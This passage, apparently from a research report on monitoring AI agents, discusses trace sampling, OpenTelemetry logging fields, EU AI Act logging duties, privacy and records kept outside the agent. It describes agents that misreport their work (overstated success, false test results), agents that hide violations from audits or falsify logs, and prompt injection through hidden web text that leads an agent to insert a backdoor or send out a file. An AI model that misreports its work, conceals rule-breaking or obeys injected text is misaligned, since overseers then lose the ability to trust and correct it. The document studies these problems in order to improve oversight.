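At peak load, tail sampling captured even fewer of the marked requests than head sampling did, because 98.8% of the traces it saved were incomplete. The experiment shows that Hindsight can collect the traces a trigger selects. It does not test whether triggers select the right requests, because the researchers gave the marks to both tail sampling and Hindsight.

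Hindsight also works only if the trigger fires quickly. Its default buffer of one gigabyte per machine holds about a minute of data. With a tenth of that memory, it captured more than 90% of the marked requests when the trigger came three seconds late, but less than 20% when it came 6.4 seconds late. If the trigger were a supplier's complaint about an unpaid invoice, it would come weeks after the data was gone.

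Tail sampling is harder to time for agent runs. A tail sampler typically waits about ten seconds for a request's spans to arrive. According to *TrajectoryDB*, consecutive requests from one agent session can be hours or days apart, and a few sessions last for weeks, so software can't easily tell when a run is over. But text from agent runs is compact enough that a company could buffer it on disk for months.

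### Runs that look successful

Tail and retroactive sampling both need a rule that detects the misbehaviour. Huo and colleagues note that an agent can fail silently, whereas an ordinary program often raises an error at the point of failure. In the supplier run, the API call succeeded and the address was correct, so a rule that selects for errors or delays would discard the trace.

Such runs may be common. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested three models as customer service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. They found that 27–78% of the runs the benchmark scored as successes contained a violation, such as breaking company policy, misquoting it, or claiming an action the agent had not taken. These figures rely on GPT-5's judgment and include lesser faults, such as leaving a customer's question unanswered.

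Better rules can find some of these runs. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 coding runs that had passed their tests and classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent had, for example, retried blindly or failed to check its work. Its program finds them without calling a model, by comparing each run with other successful runs at the same task. That works for a benchmark, where many agents attempt the same task, but would be harder for a company whose tasks vary. A lucky pass is also a sign of poor work, but the agent may have done no harm.

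In *Signals*, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) select runs using rules that don't need comparison runs. Their software looks for failed tool calls, loops, and signs of confusion, frustration or satisfaction in the user's messages. The researchers used it to select 100 customer service runs, and chose another 100 for their length and 100 at random. Three annotators then judged whether each run gave a developer a plausible idea for improving the agent.

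| Selection method | Informative runs | Informative among successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | 82% | 66.7% |
| At least ten user messages | 74% | 50.0% |
| Random | 54% | 41.3% |

Selecting runs by signals clearly beat random selection, including among successful runs, but its overall lead over the length rule could be due to chance. The study measured how useful the selected runs were, not how many bad runs the method missed. In the supplier case, none of the warning signals would appear. If the clerk thanked the agent, the satisfaction signal might select the run as an example of good work. A reviewer who then read the whole trace could still notice the account number.

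A rule written for the specific harm would do much better. In the earlier example of a million supplier runs, a rule that kept every run with a changed account would store about 1% of the runs, including 90 of the 100 bad ones. A random 1% would include about one bad run. But somebody has to think of the rule beforehand, and the software has to read the contents of each call before discarding them.

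Many engineers combine the methods, and MLflow recommends a small random sample alongside rules for errors, delays and rare operations. The random sample gives an unbiased picture of ordinary runs, but it would almost certainly miss the ten bad runs that the bank account rule did not catch.

### Keeping a pattern of every run

Huang and colleagues propose keeping part of every trace instead of discarding most traces. Their system, Mint, separates each trace into a pattern that many traces share and the values that vary. It stores the pattern for every trace but the values only for selected ones. This cut storage to 2.7% of the original volume on average. Alibaba had used Mint in production for more than two months when they wrote the paper.

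In the supplier case, Mint would probably discard the account number unless it had selected the run. The pattern might still show that the request included a bank account field, which would be suspicious if most address corrections don't include one. But if the software always sends the supplier's entire record, this request and an ordinary address correction would have the same pattern.

### Storing agent traces with their history

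Keeping agent traces whole may cost less than their size suggests, because they are so repetitive. Each request to a model repeats the conversation so far, so saving every request separately stores the same text many times. *TrajectoryDB* estimates that a data centre with a million fully used H100 chips would generate about 35 petabytes a day this way. But when the researchers compressed records from their own model service with a standard program, the records shrank to a twentieth of their size.

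Storing only the new messages each time would save more space, but it doesn't work when the agent's software changes earlier ones. This happened in 80% of sessions in the researchers' data, for instance when the software compacted the context or cut long tool results. *TrajectoryDB* therefore proposes a database that can reconstruct the history from before each compaction. Suppose the clerk had begun by telling the agent not to touch payment details, and a compaction had dropped that instruction. In the compacted history, the agent would appear never to have received it. With the earlier history, an investigator could find both the instruction and the compaction that removed it.

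The second proposal is to link every judgment about a run to its evidence. The database would store what the judge read, which model it was, what criterion it applied and which parts of the trace supported its verdict. If a company later learned that its monitor had been reading summaries without account numbers, it could find every run the monitor had cleared from those summaries and check those runs again. The links would not show what a judge had overlooked, and they would be of little use if the company had already deleted the traces.

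*TrajectoryDB* proposes a database that its researchers have not yet built. An existing auditing engine already implements parts of the idea. It stores traces, definitions of measures and evaluation results together, so a user can look up the run behind a score. Wang and colleagues built it to compare agents on benchmarks, where the operator controls the whole run and can record it from the start.

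## The case for collecting less: privacy, cost and logging standards

Researchers can store every message in a benchmark without exposing anyone because the customers are usually invented, but a company's agents handle real people's data. In the supplier case, the full trace would hold bank details, perhaps a password, and 40 screenshots of whatever else was on the screen, such as other suppliers' invoices or a private message from a colleague.

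People who favour collecting less argue that a company can't leak data it never collected. A store of traces is an attractive target because it combines data from every system the agents use. A company normally keeps its accounts, personnel files and product designs apart and gives different staff access to each. If agents work with all three and their traces go to one place, a single stolen login could expose data from all of them.

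Data protection law also favours collecting less. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and to keep it only as long as that purpose requires. That limit is hard to reconcile with the investigators' main argument that nobody knows beforehand which details will matter. A company can give security as its purpose, but it still has to justify how much it keeps and for how long. The law covers the clerk's messages and a sole trader's bank details, though not a large supplier's. People can also ask for a copy of their data or for its deletion, and finding one person's data in millions of screenshots is difficult.

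Cost is a weaker argument, at least for text. Storing the 400 gigabytes estimated earlier for a million runs is cheap. Protecting the data, controlling access to it and answering deletion requests probably cost more than storing it.

### What OpenTelemetry's conventions include by default

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI reflect these concerns. They set the names and meanings of log fields so that one tool can read logs from many agents. According to the database company Greptime (2026), OpenTelemetry formed the group responsible for the conventions in April 2024 to cover calls to language models, and the group has since extended its work to agents, tool calls and the recording of content.

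OpenTelemetry's *Attribute requirement levels* defines four requirement levels, and each field has one of them. Logging software must always fill in a required field, and must fill in a conditionally required field whenever a stated condition holds. It should include a recommended field by default if the value is readily available. It should include an opt-in field only if the user has asked for it, and software that doesn't let users opt in must leave the field out. OpenTelemetry recommends the opt-in level for data that take substantial resources to retrieve or that might create a security or privacy risk.

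The table sorts the main fields for agents and tools. It follows the April 2026 text of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, with one later change to the tool name.

| Level | Span for running an agent | Span for a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Operation name, provider name | Operation name, tool name |
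| Conditionally required | Error type, agent name and version, conversation ID, requested model | Error type |
| Recommended | Model that replied, token counts, reason the model stopped, model settings | Call ID, tool description, tool type |
| Opt-in | Input messages, output messages, system instructions, tool definitions | Arguments, result |

In April 2026, OpenTelemetry changed the tool name from a recommended field to a required one but left arguments and results opt-in.

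By default, the log shows which agent and tool ran but not what the agent read, wrote or sent. OpenTelemetry explains that instructions, messages and outputs are sensitive and often large. Storing them may be expensive or break regulations, and a company may want to control access to user data separately from operational data.

### The supplier run in two log entries

Suppose the agent made its API call with a tool named `update_supplier`. With default settings, the log entry might look like this:

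```
name:                   execute_tool update_supplier
start:                  14:32:07.120
end:                    14:32:07.480
gen_ai.operation.name:  execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name:       update_supplier
gen_ai.tool.type:       function
gen_ai.tool.call.id:    call_0031
```

If an administrator had switched on content for tool calls, the entry would have two more fields:

```
gen_ai.tool.call.arguments:  {"supplier": 118,
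                              "address": "14 Mill Lane, Leeds",
                              "bank_account": "40718823"}
gen_ai.tool.call.result:     {"status": "updated"}
```

A monitor could find the changed bank account only in the entry with content. The default entry would be the same, apart from small timing differences, if the agent had sent only the address, so a monitor that read only that entry could do little better than chance at detecting the change.

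Even the entry with content doesn't prove that anything went wrong. To see that the clerk asked only for a new address, the monitor would need the input messages, which are a separate opt-in field on a different span. It would also need the old account number, which might be logged in an earlier tool result.

The same content can also appear in more than one place in a log. When a model requests a tool call, its output message includes the arguments, and later requests to the model usually repeat that message as part of the history. An administrator who logged messages but not tool arguments would therefore still store the account number, possibly dozens of times in a 40-step run. The repetition would make the number easier for an investigator to find but harder to redact completely.

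The default fields are more useful when a call fails. In the version of the case where the accounting software refused the agent's request and the agent then found an administrator's key, the log would show a call with error type 403, then a successful call to the same tool. A monitor could flag that pattern without access to any content, but it would not detect that the agent had changed identity between the calls.

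TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* makes a related criticism. A developer can identify which software ran from the agent's name, ID and version, but an auditor wants to know who authorised the agent, under what constraints, and whether those constraints held. In the supplier case, a field recording "authorised to change: postal address" might be more useful to a monitor than a full transcript, and would contain much less private data.

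OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release. Companies already use them, and according to the monitoring company Honeycomb, Claude Code sets several of the fields itself, including the tool name. Software built for version 1.36.0 or earlier is supposed to keep using the old version unless the user chooses the new one, so a monitor that reads logs from several agents may have to handle both.

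### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets logging duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. An agent that corrects addresses in accounting software would probably not be high-risk, so these rules might not require its operator to log anything. The table lists the main duties, based on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*.

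| Article | What it requires | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | None |
| 19 | The provider (the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must keep the logs under its control | Six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must keep the logs under its control | Six months |

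Six months is a minimum, and the period must also suit the system's purpose. Other EU or national law can set a different period, and both articles mention data protection law in particular. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

Article 12 describes the events to record by their purpose. The log must help people identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and it must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance by features such as their faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. For other systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to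 record, according to appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*.

It is therefore unclear whether Article 12 covers content. A company could argue that a default OpenTelemetry entry records the event, since it shows that the agent called a tool at 14:32. A regulator could reply that the entry doesn't help anyone identify a risk if it looks the same for harmless and harmful calls. The regulator's reading fits the article's stated purpose better, but no regulator has had to enforce the article yet.

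The retention rules apply only to logs that the system generates, so a company whose system records no content can comply by keeping a log without content for six months.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

These logging duties were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Article 12 will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk AI built into certain regulated products from 2 August 2028.

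The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. Companies that follow a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised, are legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

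The international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, isn't finished either. National standards bodies could vote on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. It had reached the final draft stage by June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). The draft of a separate European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to national members for comment in May.

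StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes ISO/IEC 24970 as covering common capabilities, requirements and an information model for event logging, for use with a risk management system. This suggests that companies will decide what to log based on the risks they have identified. If so, a company that had identified the risk of wrong addresses but not of payment fraud might not log changes to bank accounts.

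Some researchers think recording more content would still leave out important information. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for Article 12 when people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks. It proposes recording when authority passes between a person and the system, when a person reviews the work, how they correct mistakes and who owns the final decision. The paper's examples are an invented hiring process and a public legal case about Air Canada, so it doesn't show that such logs would help a monitor catch more bad runs.

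US standards work on agent logs is at an earlier stage. In a February 2026 concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology asked how agents could log their actions in a tamper-proof and verifiable way. The paper invited comments and did not create a logging requirement.

### When the model provider keeps nothing

A company that keeps no content may be unable to recover it from its model provider. The provider receives every message the agent's software sends to the model, but providers also limit what they keep. In 2025, OpenAI's terms for API customers allowed it to keep prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law required it. Approved customers could have zero data retention, which excluded their content from those logs.

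If a company combined zero retention with OpenTelemetry's defaults, neither it nor the provider would have a lasting copy of the agent's messages. The supplier's new account number might then survive only in the accounting software. Articles 19 and 26 wouldn't help even if the agent were high-risk, because they only require organisations to keep logs they control.

Zero retention also prevents a provider from correcting its mistakes. Anthropic could check what its inactive classifier had missed, but only in conversations it had stored. Zero retention may still be reasonable for a customer who handles medical or legal secrets, because a leak could do more harm than a missed case of misuse.

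### Redaction

Companies can also keep some content while limiting the harm it could cause, for example by redacting it before storage. OpenTelemetry allows logging software to run a company's own code to remove or replace sensitive values in messages before recording them. This option is for messages and instructions, so a company that also records arguments on tool spans may need to redact those separately.

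How much a monitor can still detect depends on what replaces the value. If asterisks replace the account number, the monitor can see that the request included a bank account, but not whether the account was new. A keyed hash, which is a code computed from the number and a secret key, preserves more because the same number always produces the same code. By comparing codes, a monitor could tell that a supplier's account had changed, or that ten suppliers suddenly had the same account, without learning any of the numbers.

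The key is essential because an eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values. Without the key, anyone could hash them all in seconds and see which one matched. Even with it, the codes show which runs involved the same account, and that link may be sensitive.

Redaction software has to recognise a sensitive value before it can replace it. Recognising one is easy in a field named `bank_account` and much harder in a screenshot or an email that mentions the number in passing. Overly broad redaction rules might remove every eight-digit number, including order numbers that an investigator needs, and nobody can recover those if the original no longer exists.

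A company can go further and store only the answer to a particular question, such as "bank account changed: yes". This record contains almost nothing worth stealing, but it doesn't help answer other questions.

### Separate content stores

For live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference to it on the span. A company can encrypt that store and give fewer people access to it. An engineer investigating a slow tool could see the default fields, and a fraud investigator could follow the reference to read the account number.

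This arrangement keeps all the evidence, but it doesn't help a monitor that reads only the spans. In the supplier run, such a monitor would have no reason to follow the reference, because nothing in the default entry looks unusual. The arrangement therefore mainly helps investigators who already suspect something, unless the company also gives an automated monitor access to the content.

The references can also fail. OpenTelemetry hasn't yet agreed on a common way to write them, and its text has only a note to add one later, so one company's tool may be unable to follow references written by another company's software. If a company deletes content sooner than spans, older references will point to content that no longer exists. If it loses the encryption key, it can't read any of the content.

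Sampling creates the opposite problem: the store may hold the contents of a call with no span pointing to them, because the code that uploads content is supposed to run whether or not the company keeps the span. An investigator could still find the account number by searching the store directly, but only if the company had made the store searchable.

### Short retention and legal holds

Deleting content quickly limits how much an intruder can steal. If a company's agents complete runs at a steady rate, the number stored at any time is proportional to how long the company keeps each one.

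| Retention | Runs in the store |
|---|---|
| 30 days | About 82,000 |
| Six months | 500,000 |
| 30 months, as under the former US federal rule M-21-31 | 2.5 million |

The benefit of keeping runs longer depends on how long problems take to surface. In the supplier case, the company might pay the next invoice after 30 days and hear from the unpaid supplier two weeks later. By then a 30-day limit would have deleted the trace, but a 90-day limit would have preserved it. The 90-day limit would also keep about half as many runs as the six-month minimum for high-risk systems. A company could choose its limit by checking how long past complaints and audits took to arrive, though a limit based on typical cases would still delete the traces of frauds that surface more slowly.

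A legal hold suspends deletion when an organisation expects a lawsuit or an investigation, so a company can keep most records briefly and a few for years. But a hold can save only records that still exist, and staff need a reason to impose one. In the supplier case, the reason would be the complaint, which would arrive after the records had been deleted under the 30-day limit.

### Tiered access

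Companies can also keep content and restrict who may read it. For example, an automated monitor might read everything, while staff see only its alerts and need approval from two people to open the underlying messages. This protects the clerk from curious colleagues and limits what a thief could read with an ordinary employee's login. It doesn't protect against someone who breaks into the monitor or steals the login of a person with full access.

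Restricting people's access to message content need not reduce detection much if the automated monitor can still read it. If the monitor is also restricted to default fields, it won't raise an alert about the supplier run, so nobody will ask to open the messages. Getting approval to open them also takes time, which matters if a payment is due within hours.

Restricting access to logs also makes it harder to check what the monitor misses by reading a random sample of runs that raised no alert. A company that allows access only after an alert can't read such a sample. It could let a few trained reviewers read a small sample and record every run they open, but most of the data would belong to people who did nothing wrong, and the company would have to accept some intrusion into their privacy.

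The company may not need another copy of the supplier's account number in its agent logs. Accounting software often keeps its own history of changes, with old and new values, and its access controls already cover bank details. The agent's log would then need only enough to identify the matching change, such as the time, the supplier and the call ID. The accounting software would not record the clerk's instruction or the agent's reasoning, so an investigator could establish that the account number had changed but might not learn why.

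## The case for records made outside the agent

Another advantage of the accounting software's change history is that the agent doesn't write it. Most traces come from the agent's own software, so even a complete one is closer to testimony than to independent evidence. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents that involve several agents, objects that "the record is produced by the suspects". People who share this view want a second record from the operating system, the network or the service the agent acted on.

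An agent's record can be wrong without any intent to deceive. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. If the model requests several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the records lacked tool calls that the model had made, and nothing in them indicated a gap.

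Readers are poor at noticing such problems. The researchers made one change to each of 115 records and asked three models to spot the altered copies. The best model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Human readers, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% and 10%. The researchers had refined the changes until a strong model couldn't pick them out side by side, so cruder errors might be easier to notice.

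A hash chain can show that nobody changed a record after the software wrote it, but not that the record was true. Each entry includes a code computed from the previous entry, so a later edit breaks the chain. When Dai and colleagues made one agent's software write false records in 28 runs, the records from all 28 passed the hash-chain check. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework's own software.

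### Intent and effect

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap between two kinds of record. An application log shows the instructions, the model's replies and the tools it chose, but may not show what those tools then did. A system-call log, like the audit logs that intrusion investigators use, records programs' requests to the operating system, so it shows effects but not their purpose.

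For example, an agent told to tidy up some code might read a web page containing hidden malicious instructions and insert a backdoor. The application log would show that a script ran successfully, and the system-call log would show a command shell writing to a file. Each entry would look normal on its own.

A single tool call can start many other programs. *AgentSpy* (2026), which compares agents' behaviour across runs, therefore logs the system calls of the agent and all its subprocesses, including the files, programs and network hosts they use.

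### How AgentSight joins the two

AgentSight uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to files, memory and the network. An administrator attaches an eBPF program to a chosen point, and it runs whenever the computer reaches that point. This allows engineers to observe an agent without changing its code. The Linux kernel checks each eBPF program before loading it and rejects any that it can't show to be safe, for example because the program might never finish or might read invalid memory (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *Agent-Warden*).

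AgentSight works in five steps:

1. One eBPF program attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt traffic in libraries such as OpenSSL. It copies messages to the model before encryption and replies after decryption.
2. Another eBPF program records new processes (running programs) and selected system calls, including those that open files and connect to the network.
3. A filter in the kernel discards events from outside the agent's process tree, which consists of the agent and every process that it or its descendants started.
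4. A separate program links events to model replies. It considers which process caused an event, whether the event occurred within 100–500 milliseconds of a reply, and whether both mention the same file name, web address or command.
5. A second language model reads the linked record and explains anything that looks suspicious.

Zheng and colleagues demonstrated AgentSight on three cases. In the first, hidden text on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model gave the run a high attack score because the actions didn't fit the task. In the second, AgentSight detected a research agent repeating a web search with the same incorrect arguments. In the third, it showed that six coding agents were delaying one another by competing for locked files.

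These cases show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues don't report recall or a false alarm rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also points out that they did not run a controlled comparison between the method and a transcript alone.

### Overhead and successors

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on speed in *AgentLoupe*. They measured AgentSight again on similar tasks and compared it with their own system. The table shows how much longer each task took with monitoring.

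| Task | AgentSight (Zheng and colleagues) | AgentSight (Bao and colleagues) | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

AgentSight's average is 2.9% in both studies. The figures for single tasks are less reliable because each comes from only three or five runs and the model's response time varies.

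AgentLoupe addresses a weakness in AgentSight's matching. If a user asks an agent to schedule a nightly report, the operating system's scheduler runs the job hours later, outside the agent's process tree, so AgentSight can't connect it to the request. AgentLoupe labels each exchange with the model and passes that label to the processes, files and network connections involved. A program that later opens one of those files receives the label too. In two test attacks, the researchers used these labels to trace delayed effects back to the exchange that caused them. They have not yet measured how often the labels connect unrelated events or miss real connections.

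Agent-Warden also tracks effects through files and slowed its test workloads by 0.2–3.5%. It doesn't read model traffic, so an investigator would need another record to learn what the agent was trying to do.

### Comparing two records

Software can compare an outside record with the agent's own and report the differences. Dai and colleagues tested this with a record they call a ledger, stored where the agent's software could not write to it. The ledger holds every message to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. If an entry appears only in the ledger, the agent's record omitted it. If an entry appears only in the agent's record, the agent's software may have invented or changed it.

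In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before collecting 84 runs with GPT-5.5. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, although it found omissions SWE-agent had made itself. It did far better than any reader, but the tasks were short, with a limit of seven minutes per run.

The ledger's two halves, a copy of the messages and a process log, catch different errors. In one experiment, a false report that a test had passed reached both the model and the agent's record, so the ledger's copy of the messages contained it too. The process log held the test's exit code, which indicates success or failure. Checking the log exposed the false report in all 11 runs where one occurred and raised no alarm in 14 control runs.

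In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that an agent's own log can never establish a claim such as "a person approves every external email". In one month, a person might approve every email the agent sends. Another month might be identical except for one extra, unapproved email that the agent's software doesn't log. Both months produce the same log, so no check that uses only the log can distinguish them. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signature covers only the entries that exist.

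Proving such a claim false is easier. The auditor only has to find one email in the mail server's log that has no matching entry in a complete record of approvals, and show that the agent sent it. In Zhao's invented example, the agent's signed log lists three emails and the mail server's log lists four. The fourth might have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, so the auditor can't reach a verdict on it without another record.

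### The supplier run from outside

Outside records of the supplier run differ greatly in how much they would reveal about the bank account.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Operating system's log | A connection to the accounting server at 14:32 and some encrypted data |
| Copy of the model's messages | The new account number, if it passed through the model |
| Accounting software's change history | The old and new account numbers, the time and the login |

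The messages would contain the number if the model had written it into the API call. But if the agent had run a script that sent back an out-of-date copy of the supplier's record, the number might never have passed through the model. Either way, the change history would show the new account. In the example of a million supplier runs, a monitor that checked this history as well as the summaries could catch 90 of the 100 bad runs instead of 27, though it would raise as many false alarms as a monitor with the full traces.

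A reviewer would still have to compare the change history with the clerk's instruction. If the agent used the clerk's login, the history couldn't show which of them made the change. Giving the agent its own login would remove that doubt with little effort.

### Objections

Records made outside the agent take up space, but the amount is manageable for text. Dai and colleagues estimate that their ledger needs to be only 1.08 times the size of the records it checks, though the version they built was 2.78 times the size because it kept repeated copies of some files. System events are also hard to interpret. AgentSight's final output is an analysis written by a model, and a reviewer who reads only that analysis is again relying on a summary, even though a better record exists.

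Mistakes in matching are a more serious problem. If an agent runs several tools at once, events from all of them can fall within the same half-second. Comparing whole records can also produce errors. In an earlier test by Dai and colleagues, this method found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exemptions set beforehand. Most of these false alarms came from one harmless condition, and extending the exemptions left only one false alarm. A company that deployed such a system would probably have to test and adjust the exemptions for each agent it used.

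A company can monitor its own computers, but it can't attach an eBPF program to a supplier's server. It has to ask the supplier for a log, and the supplier may not keep one or may refuse to share it. *HANSARD* notes that when agents from several organisations work together, no one holds the whole record.

Outside monitoring can also be more intrusive than ordinary logging. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) warns that coding agents' messages contain private source code, login details and unreleased features, so companies can't assume that sending them to a central log is acceptable. It proposes assembling records locally instead. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calls an audit based on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence", but acknowledges that stronger evidence usually means keeping more personal data. It therefore proposes protecting only the records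 a verdict depends on. For the supplier run, that could be little more than the change history.

An outside record also depends on whoever controls it. Cui and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the kernel, and Dai and colleagues assume that the operator of the ledger is honest. To check the operator, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the ledger exactly. A customer with zero data retention might not be able to run this check.

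### Agents that expect an audit

An agent may behave differently if it expects someone to check the evidence. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) models an agent that can break a rule and choose how much effort to put into hiding it. The provider chooses how often to audit and how heavily to penalise violations. The penalty is part of the agent's training objective, so the provider can make it much larger than any fine a court could impose on a person.

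In simplified form, breaking the rule doesn't pay if

p > g / (qF)

Here p is the probability of an audit, g is the agent's gain from the violation after the cost of hiding it, q is the chance that an audit finds surviving evidence, and F is the penalty. If g is 1, q is 0.5 and F is 200, auditing slightly more than 1% of runs is enough to deter the violation. As q approaches zero, the required audit rate rises above 100%, and when q is zero, no penalty or audit rate works.

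Rare audits can therefore deter every type of agent in the model, but only if the evidence survives, the agent can't learn beforehand whether it will be audited, and the penalty can be greater than losing the task's reward. More frequent audits can also lower the share of rule-breaking agents that get caught, because those that still break the rules put more effort into hiding it. When agents can easily destroy the evidence, Gans and Holden recommend making violations less rewarding, for example by giving credit to an agent that stops when it has no authorised way to finish a task.

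*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. A more credible check gives agents a stronger reason to tamper with the evidence, which makes it more important to keep the record out of their reach. Some agents tried to falsify command records in the July 2026 OpenAI incident.

Both results are theoretical. Gans and Holden assume that the agent understands the odds of an audit, and they acknowledge that a penalty written into training might not change the agent's preferences. Deterrence also doesn't prevent honest mistakes. If the agent in the supplier case changed the bank account by sending back an old record, the threat of an audit would not have stopped it, but someone who checked the change history before the next payment could still correct the account number.

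## How often accounts of an agent's work are wrong

The need for fuller records depends partly on how often a short account of an agent's work is wrong. The best evidence comes from coding agents, because programming leaves detailed logs that researchers can compare with what the agent wrote. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 work reports against such logs and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%).

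The reports come from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The researchers chose sessions at random and took one report from each. One researcher labeled the claims by comparing them with the conversation and tool records that preceded the report, and a second verified the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond what the records established. Some claims of the second kind may still have been true.

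Of the 162 reports, 62 contained one unfaithful claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. Rates elsewhere could differ, because SWE-chat covers only public projects whose developers agreed to share their logs. It may also be missing sessions whose work the developer abandoned.

The study doesn't count omissions as errors, so "Updated the supplier's details" would pass as faithful. The 37% figure therefore leaves out the error that matters most in the supplier case, although it includes minor mistakes such as a wrong file count.

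### What the wrong claims said

To find out what kinds of mistakes agents make, Yang and colleagues studied a separate set of claims that the agent had corrected or admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. They sorted 339 of these claims into four categories, placing a few in more than one.

The largest category, at 69.3%, was overstated success. In one case, the agent had to update a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before accepting. It merged the code, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request tracked the contributor's copy. The user noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts.

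Misreported observations made up 13.3%. One agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors, and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". That left one line, which listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied, so the agent reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same line when it has found problems. The filter would have removed any error messages before they reached the trace, so even a monitor with the full trace could see only that the agent had filtered the output.

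In another 8.3% of claims, the agent credited a real result to the wrong thing. One agent pushed a fix to a live service and reported that it was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was run on an older version. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started.

Faulty technical explanations accounted for 12.4%. In one case, an agent was investigating why an application played no sound, and an assessment it had delegated suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that the component's output "doesn't carry audio data", although no test had isolated the cause.

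These shares cover only mistakes that users noticed and agents admitted. A developer is probably more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than a wrong explanation, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all the errors in agents' reports. Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median three) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6).

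The researchers could not classify another 56 challenged claims because the records did not show the state of the work. The agent had either admitted that each claim was wrong or corrected it, but these responses are also the agent's own account and don't establish what happened. An investigator would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as the code or the server as it was at the time.

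### Checking a report against the trace

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to list the checkable claims in a report and compare each one with the trace. FaithDetector's instructions draw on the four categories. For the baseline, they gave the same model the same reports and traces, but only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. The table shows the results on 2,356 claims.

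| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Flags that were right (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Faithful claims flagged by mistake | 2.2% | 4.2% |

These rates imply that about 480 of the claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed about 63 of them and the baseline missed about 195. In one case, an agent reported a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. Only FaithDetector detected the difference.

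Both methods had the trace, so the gap between them comes from how the model used it. A company that gives its monitor full traces but a vague instruction might still miss two in five unfaithful claims. FaithDetector's score may be somewhat too high, because the researchers acknowledge that their labels could contain the same errors it makes.

### Why a report can be false without deceit

An agent can misunderstand its own work and falsely report that a change did what it was meant to do. In another SWE-chat case, a developer complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and said that this "ensures tables exist", but the same errors appeared after a restart. When the developer objected, the agent re-read the code and found that the code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment.

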